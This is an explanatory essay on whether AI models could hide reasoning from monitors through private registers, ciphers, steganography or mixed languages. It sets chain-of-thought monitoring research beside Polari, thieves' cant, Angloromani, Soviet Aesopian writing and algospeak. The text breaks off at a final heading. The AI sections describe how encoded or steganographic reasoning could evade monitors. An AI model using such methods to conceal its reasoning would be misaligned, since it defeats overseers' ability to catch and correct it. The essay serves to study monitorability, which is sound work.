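# Could AI systems evade monitors through private registers and mixed languages?

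## What monitors read and what it takes to hide meaning from them

AI monitoring means reading what an AI system writes and does in order to catch behaviour that its developers or users do not want. The reader, called a monitor, may be a person or another program. The monitored systems are mostly large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue a passage. They now often work as agents, which carry out assigned tasks by running code, searching the web or writing to other agents. These models plan and act largely in words, so a monitor relies mostly on those words and can do its job only to the extent that they mean what they appear to mean.

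Thieves, travelling entertainers and writers under censorship have often talked or written fluently in front of the authorities while hiding their meaning. In linguistics, a register is a variety of language that belongs to a group or a situation, such as legal English. A register becomes private when its words carry meanings that outsiders do not know. Researchers have begun to test whether language models could develop private registers, or use ciphers or mixed languages to hide meaning, and whether readers would notice.

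### Why models write out their reasoning

A reasoning model asked to multiply 47 by 36 may first write that 47 times 30 is 1,410, 47 times 6 is 282, and the two add up to 1,692. This working text is called its chain of thought. For a larger task, it can run to many pages and include plans, false starts and guesses about what the user wants.

Researchers first got chains of thought by asking models to write out their reasoning, which improved the models' performance. But such text is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as anything else a model writes, as Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Developers train reasoning models differently, using reinforcement learning that rewards good outcomes and leaves the model to find the text that leads to them. In the simplest version, nobody grades the reasoning itself. The model keeps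 producing it because it helps earn the reward, so it may contain things that training has discouraged in the final answer, such as an intention to cheat.

Another reason is the models' design. Nearly all leading systems are Transformers, in which information passes up through a fixed stack of layers each time the model produces a token (a word or a piece of one). The upper layers' results can reach the lower layers only if the model writes a token and then reads it back as input. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the stack can perform must therefore pass through the text at some point, with the chain of thought serving as working memory.

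The cryptography blog post *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* explains that people who use these models through a chat window usually see only a summary of the model's reasoning, while the provider keeps the raw text on its own servers. Some providers also send an encrypted copy to the applications that call their models. The provider adds this encryption, which is unrelated to whether the model has disguised anything in the text.

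### What a monitor does with it

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a program that fails its tests. The agent opens a file, changes four lines and reports that every test now passes. The edit looks routine to a monitor that reads only the agent's actions, but a monitor that also reads the chain of thought may find, just before the edit, a remark that changing the tests would be quicker than fixing the program.

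Korbak and colleagues define a chain-of-thought monitor as an automated system that reads a model's reasoning, together with other relevant information, and flags what looks suspicious or harmful. The developer can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or investigate further. Overseers look for more than misconduct. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) includes honest mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions and the pursuit of unapproved strategies. It defines monitorability as how well overseers can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

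People can do this reading, but agents produce far more text than people can get through. Developers now commonly use a second language model to read the agent's actions, its chain of thought or both, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). Inside AI companies, such monitors have become the main form of oversight for the agents the companies run for themselves, and developers often build them from their own internal models, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026). This complicates the question of secret codes, because a monitor from the same family as the agent may have picked up the same odd vocabulary in training. It could then understand a passage that baffles a human reader, or it could fail to flag the passage because nothing in it seems odd.

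### Why readable reasoning is useful, and how developers could lose it

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* is a position paper by about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK institute, and various universities and smaller organisations. It gives two reasons for monitoring. A model has to think out loud to finish some tasks, and it tends to do so on easier ones too. The second reason is weaker because that tendency can change.

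If a harmful project takes long planning, such as a model copying itself off its developer's servers without anyone noticing, the model has to do some of that planning in text because it needs the text as working memory. Korbak and colleagues call this the externalised reasoning property. It holds that a Transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently hard tasks, and that "by default, humans can understand this chain of thought."

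The first half of the argument, that models need to write things down, follows from how they work. The second half, that people can read what they write, is less secure. Models learn language from human writing, so they tend to use words the way people do, but their architecture doesn't require it. The position paper acknowledges that a model could in principle give its tokens completely different meanings that nobody else can decode. So the need to write things down, though it is the best argument for monitoring, gives no protection against a private register, and the only protection is the models' tendency to use words the way people do.

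Korbak and colleagues describe four ways in which developers could lose readable reasoning. The first is more reinforcement learning. When reward depends only on results, little keeps the reasoning in ordinary English, and with enough training it may drift. The second is direct supervision of the chain of thought, where the developer rewards reasoning that is shorter, in a certain style, or free of offensive content. The reasoning may then reflect less faithfully how the model reaches its decisions. The third is training the model's answers to please people, which may also change the reasoning because the same network writes both. The fourth is new architectures that do their long reasoning in internal numbers and don't need to write it out. The first three could in principle leave a monitor with text it misreads, and the fourth might leave it with no reasoning to read.

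Because of the danger of tidying up the reasoning, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, recommends in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that, other things being equal, companies should not train chains of thought to "look nice". It also declines to recommend that companies publish them, because a public audience would create pressure to sanitise them. Korbak and colleagues saw the same risk but thought it might be worth taking, because users who can read the reasoning can report problems in it. They made no recommendation either way on publication. Both documents also acknowledge that supervising the reasoning might sometimes make a model safer, enough to justify some loss of readability.

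Neither treats monitoring as sufficient. A model can write a harmless-looking chain of thought and do its objectionable reasoning internally, if that reasoning is short enough, and some harmful acts may take very little reasoning. More advanced models might also learn to obscure their reasoning deliberately. The outlook has worsened since 2025. Taylor and colleagues find that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more capable.

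### Five things that look alike from outside

A monitor may fail to understand a passage, or misunderstand it, for several quite different reasons. Suppose a clerk in a sorting office has a single message to pass on, that a letter will be late.

The clerk might write in jargon, "That one missed the trunk, so it goes out on second wave." The trunk is the overnight lorry and a wave is a round of deliveries. The clerk is hiding nothing, and any colleague would understand. Linguists call a group's special vocabulary a cant when the group uses it partly to exclude outsiders, though the words may be the same as in ordinary jargon.

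The clerk could write the note in French, as "La lettre aura du retard" ("The letter will be late"). This might hide its meaning from the supervisor, but millions of people and most language models can read French, so it is a poor way to evade an automated monitor. Bilingual people often switch languages within a sentence without trying to hide anything. Linguists call this code-switching, though it involves no secret code.

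Using a cipher that replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet, the clerk writes "Uif mfuufs xjmm cf mbuf." Anyone can see that the message has a hidden meaning, though not immediately what it is.

Steganography hides the fact that there is a message. For example, a clerk writes "Lovely afternoon, tea excellent", and a friend who knows the scheme reads the first letter of each word to get "late". The innocent sentence is called the cover text. In the classical definition, an inspector should be unable to tell whether a text contains a hidden message.

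Finally, the clerk writes, "Snow has closed the mountain road, so the letter will be late." This is plain English with nothing to decode. But the clerk knows nothing about the road and tells every customer that the letter will be late, so the explanation played no part in the answer. Researchers call a chain of thought unfaithful when it misrepresents how the model reached its answer in this way. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) distinguish two forms of unfaithfulness from the use of a code. In post-hoc rationalisation, the model settles on its answer before or early in the reasoning, then works backwards to a justification. In internalised reasoning, the model uses the time it spends writing to compute, but the words are filler.

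An unfaithful chain of thought can mislead a monitor as badly as a cipher can, but it needs a different remedy because decoding cannot recover reasoning that was never in the text. Liu and colleagues, and Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, both mark this difference by calling encoded reasoning "load-bearing". The model relies on those particular tokens to get its answer and does worse without them.

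The terminology is unsettled. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a taxonomy from the forum LessWrong, groups jargon, language mixing, ungrammatical shorthand and invented languages as "linguistic drift", and asks researchers to stop calling them steganography. That is reasonable, because "steganography" implies a concealed second meaning, which a strange passage may not have. "Illegible reasoning" is a safer name for a chain of thought that readers cannot follow, whatever the cause.

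Whether a text is legible depends on who is reading it. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, give the example of a French text, which may be full of information and still be useless to a reader who knows only English. Skaf and colleagues likewise define reasoning as hidden only relative to a given monitor, so a more powerful monitor may understand it.

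### Hidden messages and hidden reasoning

Codes also differ in purpose. In steganographic messaging, a model hides information it already has in a cover text for someone else to extract. The clerk with the tea did this, already knowing that the letter was late before choosing any words.

In encoded reasoning, a model works through a problem step by step in a form that outsiders cannot read, without trying to make the text look innocent. In steganographic reasoning, the model also works step by step, but hides the steps in text that seems to be about something else. According to the paper *NEST*, steganographic reasoning requires a model to compute an intermediate result and fit it into a coherent answer to an unrelated question, both in a single pass through the network.

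Published work does not always keep these apart. Roger and Greenblatt's *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023) defined encoded reasoning as the use of steganography to hide intermediate steps, and Anwar and colleagues treat "encoded" and "steganographic" reasoning as synonyms. The narrower usage is useful because the obstacles differ. A sender of coded messages can take time to compose them but needs a recipient who knows the code. A model that reasons in code is its own recipient. As Skaf and colleagues put it, the model passes information to its future self, and reinforcement learning can teach it to write the code and respond to it at the same time. But it has to disguise its reasoning while it is still working through the problem.

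### Six questions to ask of any code

Cases as far apart as a thieves' slang and a model's scratch work become comparable if one puts the same questions to each.

1. Who shares the code?
2. How did they learn it?
3. What pressure produced it?
4. Does the surface look ordinary?
5. Can the overseer read it?
6. How did it fail, or how might it fail?

People who share a code usually know one another or the same places. With AI, a code may be shared by two agents, by many copies of one model that never agreed on one, or by a single model and its own later steps.

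What a case of hidden communication proves depends largely on how the code was learned. People pick up slang from those who already speak it, but a model may learn a code from an instruction, from training examples written by a researcher, or through reinforcement learning without anyone having devised it. An experimenter who gives a model a cipher to use learns whether the model can use it, but not whether it would invent one.

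Asking what pressures shaped a private register is more useful than asking whether its users intended to hide something, because intention is hard to establish even in people. These pressures can include fear of the police, a reward that counts only right answers, or a penalty for certain words. A chain of thought shaped by a penalty for mentioning cheating might look as peculiar as one shaped by a reward for brevity, but only the first would be evidence of anything like concealment.

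People can easily confuse how ordinary a text looks with how readable it is. A page of mixed Chinese and English looks strange to many people, but a multilingual monitor may have no difficulty reading it. Only the friend understands the message in the note about tea, even though the note looks normal.

A code can fail if outsiders learn it, or if someone rewords the text and destroys the signal without finding it. It can also be too much work for its users. A model that reasons badly in cipher gains little from it on hard problems, which are the ones where it has to write its reasoning down.

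## Polari and the older secret vocabularies of thieves and travellers

Polari was a secret vocabulary that gay men in Britain used mainly from the 1930s to the 1970s. It took little work to learn. Nearly every speaker knew a core of about twenty words, and most added only a small sample of the hundreds of others. For most of those years sex between men was a crime, and by January 1955 more than 1,000 men in England and Wales had gone to prison for it, according to MEL Magazine. Polari let men discuss a stranger's looks on the London Underground, or their love lives in a café, without the people around them understanding.

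Much of what linguists know about Polari comes from Paul Baker of Lancaster University, who interviewed surviving speakers in the mid-1990s and whose books include *Polari* (2002) and *Fabulosa!* (2019). Writing for Lancaster University (2017), he gives the example "Vada the naff strides on the omee ajax", which means "Look at the awful trousers on the man nearby". *Vada*, *naff*, *strides*, *omee* and *ajax* are Polari, but the other words and the word order are English.

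### Where the words came from

Polari speakers inherited much of their vocabulary from people whom the authorities already distrusted. In Helen Zaltzman's podcast episode *Polari* (2019), Baker traces Polari to the cant used by criminals between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries. Around 1710, some men in London met for sex in "molly houses", where they dressed as women and used their own slang. Moral reformers arranged prosecutions that sent many of these men to prison, and their slang mixed with thieves' cant.

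Later, beggars, pedlars, and fairground and circus people spoke a slang called Parlyaree, which had many words for money, numbers and lodgings. Entertainers took it into the music halls and theatres. Sailors added words from Lingua Franca, a simplified mixed language spoken in Mediterranean ports, which is one reason so much Polari resembles Italian. The numbers, for example, begin *una, dooey, tray*. Yiddish words came from the East End of London, and speakers also picked up some French and some American air-force slang.

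Polari speakers made other words themselves, mostly by simple methods. In back slang, they said a word as if it were spelled backwards, so hair became *riah*, and face became *ecaf* and then *eek*. Rhyming slang turned feet into *plates*, from "plates of meat". A gay man was an *omee-palone*, or man-woman, and a lesbian was a *palone-omee*. Thom Cuell's review of *Fabulosa!* (2019) adds *oglefakes* (fake eyes) for spectacles and *charpering omi* (a man who searches) for a policeman. Some speakers put a French-looking ending on existing Polari words, so *nanti*, meaning "none" or "don't", became *nanteois*. The best speakers improvised, altering familiar words until even people who knew some Polari could no longer follow.

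### Learning it and using it

Older gay men taught Polari to younger ones, sometimes by sitting down with them and going through the words. Men often learned it when they first went to gay bars or joined the Merchant Navy. Lancaster University's *Polari*, a web page by Baker, also lists lesbians, female impersonators, prostitutes and theatre people among the users, and says that gay men often taught it to straight friends. No census counted Polari users, but Baker put their number at perhaps the low tens of thousands, starting from the adult population of the early 1960s and narrowing it to people likely to have met other gay people in the right places.

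The people he interviewed had only 20 to 30 words in common. He has collected almost 500 terms but doubts that any speaker knew them all, because each circle of friends added its own and pronounced the shared ones differently. A few people were so skilled that their Polari resembled a separate language with its own grammar. Everyone else dropped Polari nouns, verbs and adjectives into English.

How well Polari hid anything depended on how much of it a speaker used. A man who suspected that a new acquaintance was gay could put a single Polari word into an ordinary remark. If the acquaintance replied with another, each knew that the other was gay. If he didn't, he had probably noticed nothing. This is close to steganography, since the remark sounded innocent and the speaker could deny that he was asking anything. A whole sentence of Polari was more like a cipher, because outsiders could tell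 that they didn't know the words.

Even when Polari hid what speakers meant, their manner of speaking could also draw attention to them. *The Feints and Jabs of Polari, Britain's Gay Slang*, a Literary Hub extract from Baker's *Fabulosa!*, describes drawn-out vowels and a voice that rose and fell several times within a long word. Using Polari marked a man as camp, and Baker thinks some people who knew the words avoided them for that reason.

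Cuell quotes a warning, "gardy loo – nanti polari, charpering omi ajax", which roughly means "Look out, stop talking, policeman nearby". *Polari* could mean either speech in general or the vocabulary itself, so "nanti polari" might also have meant "no Polari". If it did, the speakers did not count on a policeman failing to recognise Polari. They also had women's names for the police, including Lily Law, Hilda Handcuffs and Betty Bracelets. Someone who called out "Betty Bracelets!" in a public toilet where men met for sex could send everyone running. Baker thinks the names also made the police seem less frightening.

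### How Polari stopped being a secret

In the 1960s up to 15 million people a week heard some Polari on the BBC radio comedy *Round the Horne*, where it was spoken by two regular characters, Julian and Sandy. The scriptwriters got the idea from the gay actors who played them, Hugh Paddick and Kenneth Williams, who chatted to each other in Polari. The writers knew little of it and kept it simple. Only about 2.5 per cent of the words in the sketches were Polari, and listeners could often work them out, as in the greeting "How bona to vada your eek again" ("How good to see your face again").

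The code still had some use despite the broadcasts. Mary Whitehouse, who campaigned against indecency in broadcasting, complained about another sketch in the programme but never about Julian and Sandy, whose lines were full of sexual jokes. Baker suspects that she couldn't object to a Polari word without explaining how she came to know it.

Baker has written that *Round the Horne* "spoiled the secret", but his own interviews suggest that other causes mattered as much. Some interviewees said that Polari already seemed old-fashioned by the late 1960s, and he told Zaltzman that the sketches were more of a swan song. In 1967 Parliament partly decriminalised sex between men, so there was less need for a secret vocabulary. Younger activists wanted to be open about their lives and disliked camp humour, which many thought sexist. In the 1970s some of them wrote in the gay magazine *Lunch* that Polari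 was ghettoising. Cheap flights to the United States brought in newer slang. When Baker surveyed 800 gay men in 2000, about half had never heard of Polari.

So exposure on the radio probably hastened a decline that had other causes. A group that still had a strong reason to keep secrets could have replaced the words the public had learned. Skilled Polari speakers were used to making up new words, but by then fewer people wanted to.

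### Thieves' cant in court

The best evidence of how people used cant comes from trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. In *The Language of Crime, or I Cant Understand You* (2025), Natasha Bailey describes several cases in which a witness repeated a cant expression and the explanation comes from either the witness or the printed record.

Catherine Walker stood trial in 1757 for picking pockets. She had apparently instructed her husband and another man while standing beside the victim, Elizabeth Riley. The word "gammon" meant that the men should walk in front of Riley and slow her down while Walker took her watch. Riley, a stranger to them, was close enough to hear the word but had no reason to connect it with her watch, and the code had to work for only a few seconds.

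In another case, from 1770, four women robbed a widow of her cloak. After a constable caught them and the widow identified them, one of the four, Catharine Goodwin, warned another, "Don't you turn pastry-cook." The words are plain English, but a note in the printed trial record explains that the phrase meant "don't inform on us".

Older cant had more invented words. Many are recorded in *A Caveat or Warening for Common Cursetors*, Thomas Harman's 1560s guide to the tricks of vagabonds. A *ken* was a house, so a *stalling-ken* was a house that received stolen goods and a *queer-ken* was a prison. *Cheat* meant roughly "thing", so a *smelling-cheat* was a nose and a *belly-cheat* was an apron. Speakers could make dozens of terms from a few parts, much as Polari speakers did with *omee*. *Language Turned Convict* (The Junket, 2012) quotes Harman as saying that in everyday conversation the thieves'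 language was "halfe mingled with English".

### Romani words in English sentences

Angloromani is the mixed speech of English and Welsh Gypsies. Its speakers are fluent in English and put words from Romani, their ancestral language, into English sentences. A page from the University of Manchester's Romani Project at Kratylos gives the example "The mush was jalling down the drom with his gry", or "The man was walking down the road with his horse." The speaker has replaced the English words for "man", "walk", "road" and "horse" with Romani ones. The verb *jal* takes the English ending *-ing*, and the rest of the sentence is English.

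*Angloromani* (Matras, Gardner and colleagues, 2007) draws on recorded interviews with 24 speakers, each lasting an hour or two. The researchers asked speakers to translate items from a list of about 1,500 English words and encouraged them to recall occasions when they had used the language. Each speaker produced between 85 and 350 words that they regarded as Romani. Like Polari speakers, they make new words from old ones. A potato is a *puvvengra*, from the word for earth, and carrots are *lola puvvengries*, or red potatoes. A hospital is a *bori nafli ken*, or big ill house, and *ken* may come from thieves' cant.

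Nobody designed Angloromani as a code. Until the nineteenth century many British Gypsies spoke Romani with its own grammar, and they had probably been mixing it with English for a long time. A word list from 1615–16 already contains "to be corde" ("to be whipped"), a Romani verb with an English ending. According to Matras and Adamou (2020), some linguists think speakers then replaced the entire grammar of Romani with that of English, but others dispute this. Matras and colleagues think families gradually stopped using Romani as their everyday language and kept some of its words for special purposes.

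Warning people is one of those purposes. Speakers gave the researchers examples such as "Pen chuchi, muskara akai!" ("Say nothing, the police are here!"). A parent might tell children, "Rokker niksis, don't give them ya nav" ("Say nothing, don't give them your name"). But families also use Angloromani when no outsider is present, to scold children, call them to meals and avoid speaking too openly of death, money or lice. A speaker who calls a place *chikli* rather than dirty is judging it by the community's own standards of cleanliness. In the researchers' view, a speaker who uses a Romani word invites the listener to understand the remark in light of values they share, and secrecy is "a by-product".

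Angloromani is the closest human case to an AI model that might hide its meaning by mixing languages. Few outsiders know its words, which protects it. Mixing those words with English adds no protection and may reduce it, because the English parts give an eavesdropper clues. Some speakers considered the language private or even secret and refused to tell researchers anything about it. A widely known language can also work this way, but only if the eavesdroppers don't know it. The Junket describes Irish soldiers defending Tangier in 1680 who spoke Irish on the walls because the besieging army included English-born men.

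### The same grammar with different words

Speakers of all three codes kept English grammar and mostly kept English pronunciation. They replaced content words, such as the names of people, things and actions, and usually kept words like "the", "on" and "with". This makes a code easy to learn, because a beginner can start with one word and add others later. Speakers can also talk at a normal speed, since they build their sentences as they always have.

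The same method gives outsiders some help. Someone who hears that "the mush was jalling down the drom" can tell that a person or an animal was moving along something. After hearing the words in a few other sentences, an attentive listener could guess most of them, as radio audiences did with *bona* and *vada*. But the grammar sometimes differs a little from English. Angloromani speakers often leave out "the" or "is", as in "Mush kek juns chichi" ("The man doesn't know anything"), so a listener couldn't always recover good English by translating each word.

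The linguist M. A. K. Halliday proposed a general account of such codes in *Anti-Languages* (1976). He used "anti-society" for a group that sets itself up within a society as a conscious alternative to it, and "anti-language" for that group's way of speaking. His examples were the vagabonds of Elizabethan England, the criminal underworld of Calcutta, and Polish prisons, where inmates spoke a variety of Polish called *grypserka*.

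In its simplest form, an anti-language is an ordinary language with some of its words replaced, a process Halliday called relexicalisation. Speakers mainly replace words in the areas that matter most to the group and set it apart, so criminals have new words for crimes, victims, tools, the police and punishments.

Halliday also noticed that such groups had far more words than they needed, which he called overlexicalisation. Bhaktiprasad Mallik, who studied the Calcutta underworld, had recorded 21 words for a bomb and 41 for the police. A few were technical terms for particular kinds, but most were synonyms. Halliday thought that speakers produced them partly to compete in verbal skill and partly to express different attitudes. Polari's many women's names for the police fit this explanation, since one name would have been enough for a warning.

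Some of the Calcutta terms had no equivalent in standard Bengali. One verb meant to swallow a stolen object to avoid detection, and one noun meant someone who abandons a victim at a crossroads after a robbery. To understand such words, an outsider had to learn something about the trade as well as the vocabulary.

Mallik asked 400 criminals and others on the edge of the law why they used this language, and 385 replied. Of these, 158 gave secrecy as the reason and 132 gave force of expression or verbal art. Halliday accepted that these codes had to be secret to some degree, but doubted that secrecy was the main reason they existed. He thought a group used its anti-language to create and maintain an alternative society, in which members had a different rank and identity from those the outside world gave them. In the Polish prisons, inmates divided themselves into "people" and "suckers". Selling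 the secret language to the police could make a man a sucker, and so could maliciously refusing to learn it.

The survey only partly supports Halliday, because secrecy was the most common answer. He could reply that people's reasons for using a language now don't tell us how it began, but that applies equally to the answers that support him. He also acknowledged that most of the evidence about anti-languages was at the level of travellers' tales. Baker and Matras collected better evidence through interviews, and both found that people used the words for humour, belonging and affection as well as secrecy.

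Polari fits Halliday's account more closely than Angloromani does. He held that an anti-language is nobody's mother tongue and that people learn it when they enter a new social world. Most men learned Polari this way, whereas Angloromani speakers often hear the words at home from childhood. Matras and colleagues describe a four-year-old girl who took a piece of bread from a tray meant for guests and announced, "I chored it!" ("I stole it!"). The word could have helped hide the theft, but she used it to draw attention to what she had done. If people keep up a private vocabulary for reasons other than secrecy, its existence alone is weak evidence that they are concealing anything.

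### How well the codes kept the authorities out

The authorities learned many of the words from people who knew them. The list from 1615–16 comes from the testimonies of prisoners at Winchester and contains just over a hundred words that the "Counterfett Egiptians" were said to use among themselves. By the eighteenth century, witnesses at the Old Bailey often translated cant without being asked.

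These translations were not always reliable. At a counterfeiting trial in 1789, a policeman named John Clark told the court that coiners called crowns "bulls", half-crowns "half-bulls" and shillings "bobs". The defence lawyer, Garrow, replied that Clark must have got the meanings wrong, because they would make the amounts in the account books in evidence incorrect. Knowing some cant helped the police understand a suspect, but they could still struggle to prove in court what a word meant on a particular occasion.

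Overseers could also restrict which languages people spoke. According to The Junket, slave-masters in North Africa made their captives use Lingua Franca so that the masters would hear about any plans for escape or revolt. This method needed no dictionary, but it could work only while the masters were able to enforce it.

Publishers offered glossaries to the public. One from 1699, by an author known only as B.E., promised to entertain readers and help them "to secure their Money and preserve their Lives". An advertisement printed with the Old Bailey proceedings in 1708 offered the memoirs of the robber John Hall, along with his cant and rules for avoiding thieves. Harman had warned that a glossary would not stay useful for long, because the vagabonds had already begun to invent new terms and would go on doing so.

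The glossaries are also unreliable, which is a worse problem than their age. Robin Hamilton writes in *All's Boman!* that for almost a hundred years after Harman, recorded cant in English was mostly a reworking of his list, so later writers' agreement with him is not evidence that thieves spoke this way. B.E.'s dictionary was padded differently, with only about 900 of its 4,000 entries labelled as cant, according to The Nation's *The Canting Crew*.

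Historians now distrust the whole picture of the Elizabethan underworld that these books present. In *Vagrancy, homelessness, and English Renaissance literature* (2001), Linda Woodbridge argues that the popular image of the vagrant poor was largely a literary invention that served political purposes. An editorial on the mobile poor, *Poverty and Mobility in England, 1600–1850*, reports that the traditional types of rogue vanished in "a storm of dust and lies" once historians looked at them closely. A threatening secret language made vagrants seem more organised, and it sold books. This also weakens Halliday's Elizabethan example, which relies on Harman and similar writers.

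Informants could mislead even an honest collector. The oldest record of Romani anywhere is a set of thirteen phrases, dated 1542, that an Englishman named Borde collected, probably in a tavern conversation. One phrase contains "wordey", apparently as the Romani for "word". A later scholar suggested that Borde's informant was not a Gypsy and had made the term up to fool him.

The court records are stronger evidence that people used cant to deceive, because they describe particular events and witnesses had no need to copy Harman. But they give a one-sided view of how well it worked, because thieves who used cant and were never caught do not appear in them.

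The evidence about Polari has the opposite weakness, since most of it comes from the people who used it. They could tell whether other passengers on a bus reacted, but not always whether someone had understood and kept quiet. One speaker told Baker that he and a friend, on holiday in Italy, had discussed a handsome shop assistant in Polari while the man measured their feet. The assistant understood and thanked them for the compliment. A reviewer in The Spectator Australia finds this story "staggeringly implausible", though many Polari words do resemble Italian. Angloromani speakers also know that outsiders may understand them. Matras and colleagues recorded warnings such as "Mush jins everything ya rokkerin anyway" ("The man knows everything you're saying anyway").

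The police often didn't need to understand Polari to arrest or harass men they suspected of being gay. Baker says that in the 1950s a man could be arrested for smiling and winking at a stranger in the street who turned out to be an undercover policeman. Officers could also follow and harass a man for wearing a colourful scarf and a little make-up.

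## Coded writing under censorship and platform filters

Unlike speakers of Polari or thieves' cant, who could hope that nobody in authority was listening, a writer in Tsarist or Soviet Russia knew that a censor would read every line before publication. To publish a forbidden opinion, the writer had to make the text look harmless to the censor and trust other readers to find the real meaning. Russians call this Aesopian language, after Aesop, the ancient Greek storyteller whose animal fables are really about people.

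In *On the Beneficence of Censorship*, the poet and scholar Lev Loseff (1984) explained how coded writing works under censorship. He had written this way himself before he left Leningrad in 1976. The term "Aesopian language" dates from the 1860s, and Loseff repeats the usual view that the satirist Mikhail Saltykov-Shchedrin introduced it.

### Getting a text past the censor

Loseff borrows the idea of noise from information theory, where it means anything that interferes with a message. He divides a text into matter the censor will allow (T_c), matter the censor will not allow (T_nc) and noise (N), by which he means the author's own failings, such as an odd word or a clumsy line. The censor has to remove forbidden ideas but doesn't have to improve the writing, so the failings get through:

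T_c + T_nc + N → censor → T_c + N

A writer can get forbidden material past a censor only by making it look like bad writing. An informed reader will wonder why a good writer made what the censor takes for a lapse of style.

Loseff uses "screens" for the devices that hide a text's second meaning and "markers" for those that draw attention to it. A distant setting was a common screen. Before the revolution, the magazine *Satyricon* ran stories about Persia, and its readers learned to read "shah" as "tsar". In *Letters to a Roman Friend*, Joseph Brodsky writes about the Roman Empire but mentions snowstorms and uses a Russian proverb. These markers suit Moscow better than Rome, so a reader could guess that Brodsky also had the Soviet Union in mind.

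Some writers relied on the censor's ignorance. Arkady Belinkov insulted the celebrated Soviet novelist Mikhail Sholokhov in print without naming him, using obscure words that the standard dictionaries did not list. This method would work poorly against a language model, which has probably been trained on more text than any censor has read.

### One poem, two readings

In 1971 the literary magazine *Novy mir* published "The White Buoy", a poem by Yevgeny Markin, who lived in the provincial city of Ryazan. Its hero sets out buoys on a river to warn steamers of danger. He is single and in poor health. People say, rightly or wrongly, that he is an idler with a lot of money hidden away. The poet admires his clear eyes and thinks his work is thankless. Sailors who don't know him call out "Hallo, Isaich!" from passing ships.

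A censor could take this for a poem about country life, because the details are humble and Markin uses a metre that Russian poets traditionally chose for rural subjects. Villagers also commonly greeted one another by patronymic, a name formed from the father's first name, such as *Isaich*.

Other readers knew that the Ryazan branch of the Writers' Union had expelled the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn in November 1969, and that a public slander campaign had followed. They also knew that educated Russians referred to him by his patronymic, Isaich. For them, the gossip about the buoy-keeper repeated the official charges against Solzhenitsyn, and the buoys stood for his warnings to the country. The name pointed directly to Solzhenitsyn, but it was safe to print because it was also an ordinary village greeting.

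Loseff counts Markin's poems among the rare complete successes, which left readers asking how anyone had managed to publish them. But Loseff's examples are not a fair sample. He did not want to help the censors, so he wrote only about authors who had died, emigrated, recanted or already been found out. His book leaves out better examples by people who were still working in the Soviet Union in 1984.

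### How censors caught up

Readers needed practice to find these meanings. According to Loseff, they learned to look for hidden messages in quotations only because writers had repeatedly put them there. Censors read the same magazines and learned too. Soviet film officials eventually required studios to get special permission before accepting any script with a historical or fantastic plot. This rule stopped hidden parallels without anyone having to decode them, but it also obstructed many innocent films.

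An audience's reaction could also give a code away. A Leningrad production of the comedy *Woe from Wit* opened with a line from Pushkin on the curtain, in which he cursed his luck at being born in Russia with feeling and talent. The spectators burst into applause before any actor had spoken, and a few days later the censors banned the quotation.

Readers who expected hidden meanings found them even where there were none. In 1859 the poet Alexei Apukhtin described a peasant trudging behind a wretched horse, and was upset when readers took his landscape for a political protest. He later rewrote the line so that the peasant walked briskly. In 1981 the magazine *Aurora* celebrated Leonid Brezhnev's 75th birthday in its opening pages and also printed a satire about an old hack writer who refuses to die. The satire began on page 75, and readers were sure it was about Brezhnev. Colombo, in *Звездочки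 в Сатурне* ("Stars in Saturn"), describes the same habit among readers of late Soviet spy thrillers, who found dissent in books by loyal authors. He follows the habit into present-day Russia, where everyone knew what a girl holding up a blank sheet of paper would have written on it, and the authorities arrested her.

A censor who recognised an attack could still find it awkward to say so. A provincial critic complained that a fantastic tale by Arkady and Boris Strugatsky libelled Soviet life by showing people doing pointless work amid fear, suspicion and stupid laws. *Novy mir* replied by asking what he must think of his own society if he recognised it in that description. Mary Whitehouse may have been in a similar position with Polari on the radio. An automated filter can delete a text without anyone having to explain why.

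Loseff also treats the "internal censor" that Solzhenitsyn described as a form of censorship. This is the imagined hostile critic who makes an author cut a sentence before anyone else has seen it. Training that penalises a language model for certain words may put similar pressure on what it writes.

### From censors to filters

Social media companies use programs to find most of the posts they want to remove or hide. Users try to avoid detection by changing the words they think the programs look for, a practice known as algospeak. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) point out that this reverses the aim of most secret codes, because the users want as many people as possible to understand them and only the programs to miss their meaning.

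Such words cannot stay secret for long. By 2022 newspapers were explaining that on TikTok "seggs" meant sex, "panoramic" meant the pandemic, and "le dollar bean" meant lesbian, because the app's artificial voice read "le$bian" that way. In 2023 Ella Steen, Kathryn Yurechko and Daniel Klug published 70 examples they had collected by interviewing TikTok creators. The following year Fillies and a colleague sorted these into types and showed that a language model could decode some of them.

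Chinese offers more scope for wordplay because so many of its words sound alike. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, studied Chinese reviews of American businesses on Google Maps, where some customers disguise their complaints. The Chinese for "not tasty" is *bu hao chi*. Said quickly, it sounds like *bao chi*, or "newspaper eat", and one reviewer wrote those two words in English. Chinese speakers could work out the complaint by translating the words back and saying them aloud, but a restaurant owner who relied on Google Translate could not.

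Platforms can reverse many of these disguises by applying the same rule the writer used. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Cloak!*, built a program that compares a Chinese post with a list of offensive words and with other characters that sound the same. It can recover a disguised word without having seen that disguise before, if the original is on the list. But users can also switch to dialect slang or mix scripts, and a hint may contain no offensive word in any spelling. *Lost in Pronunciation* (2025) cites earlier research in which language models caught explicit violations well, but people still had to judge the implicit ones.

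### A program that reads thieves' cant

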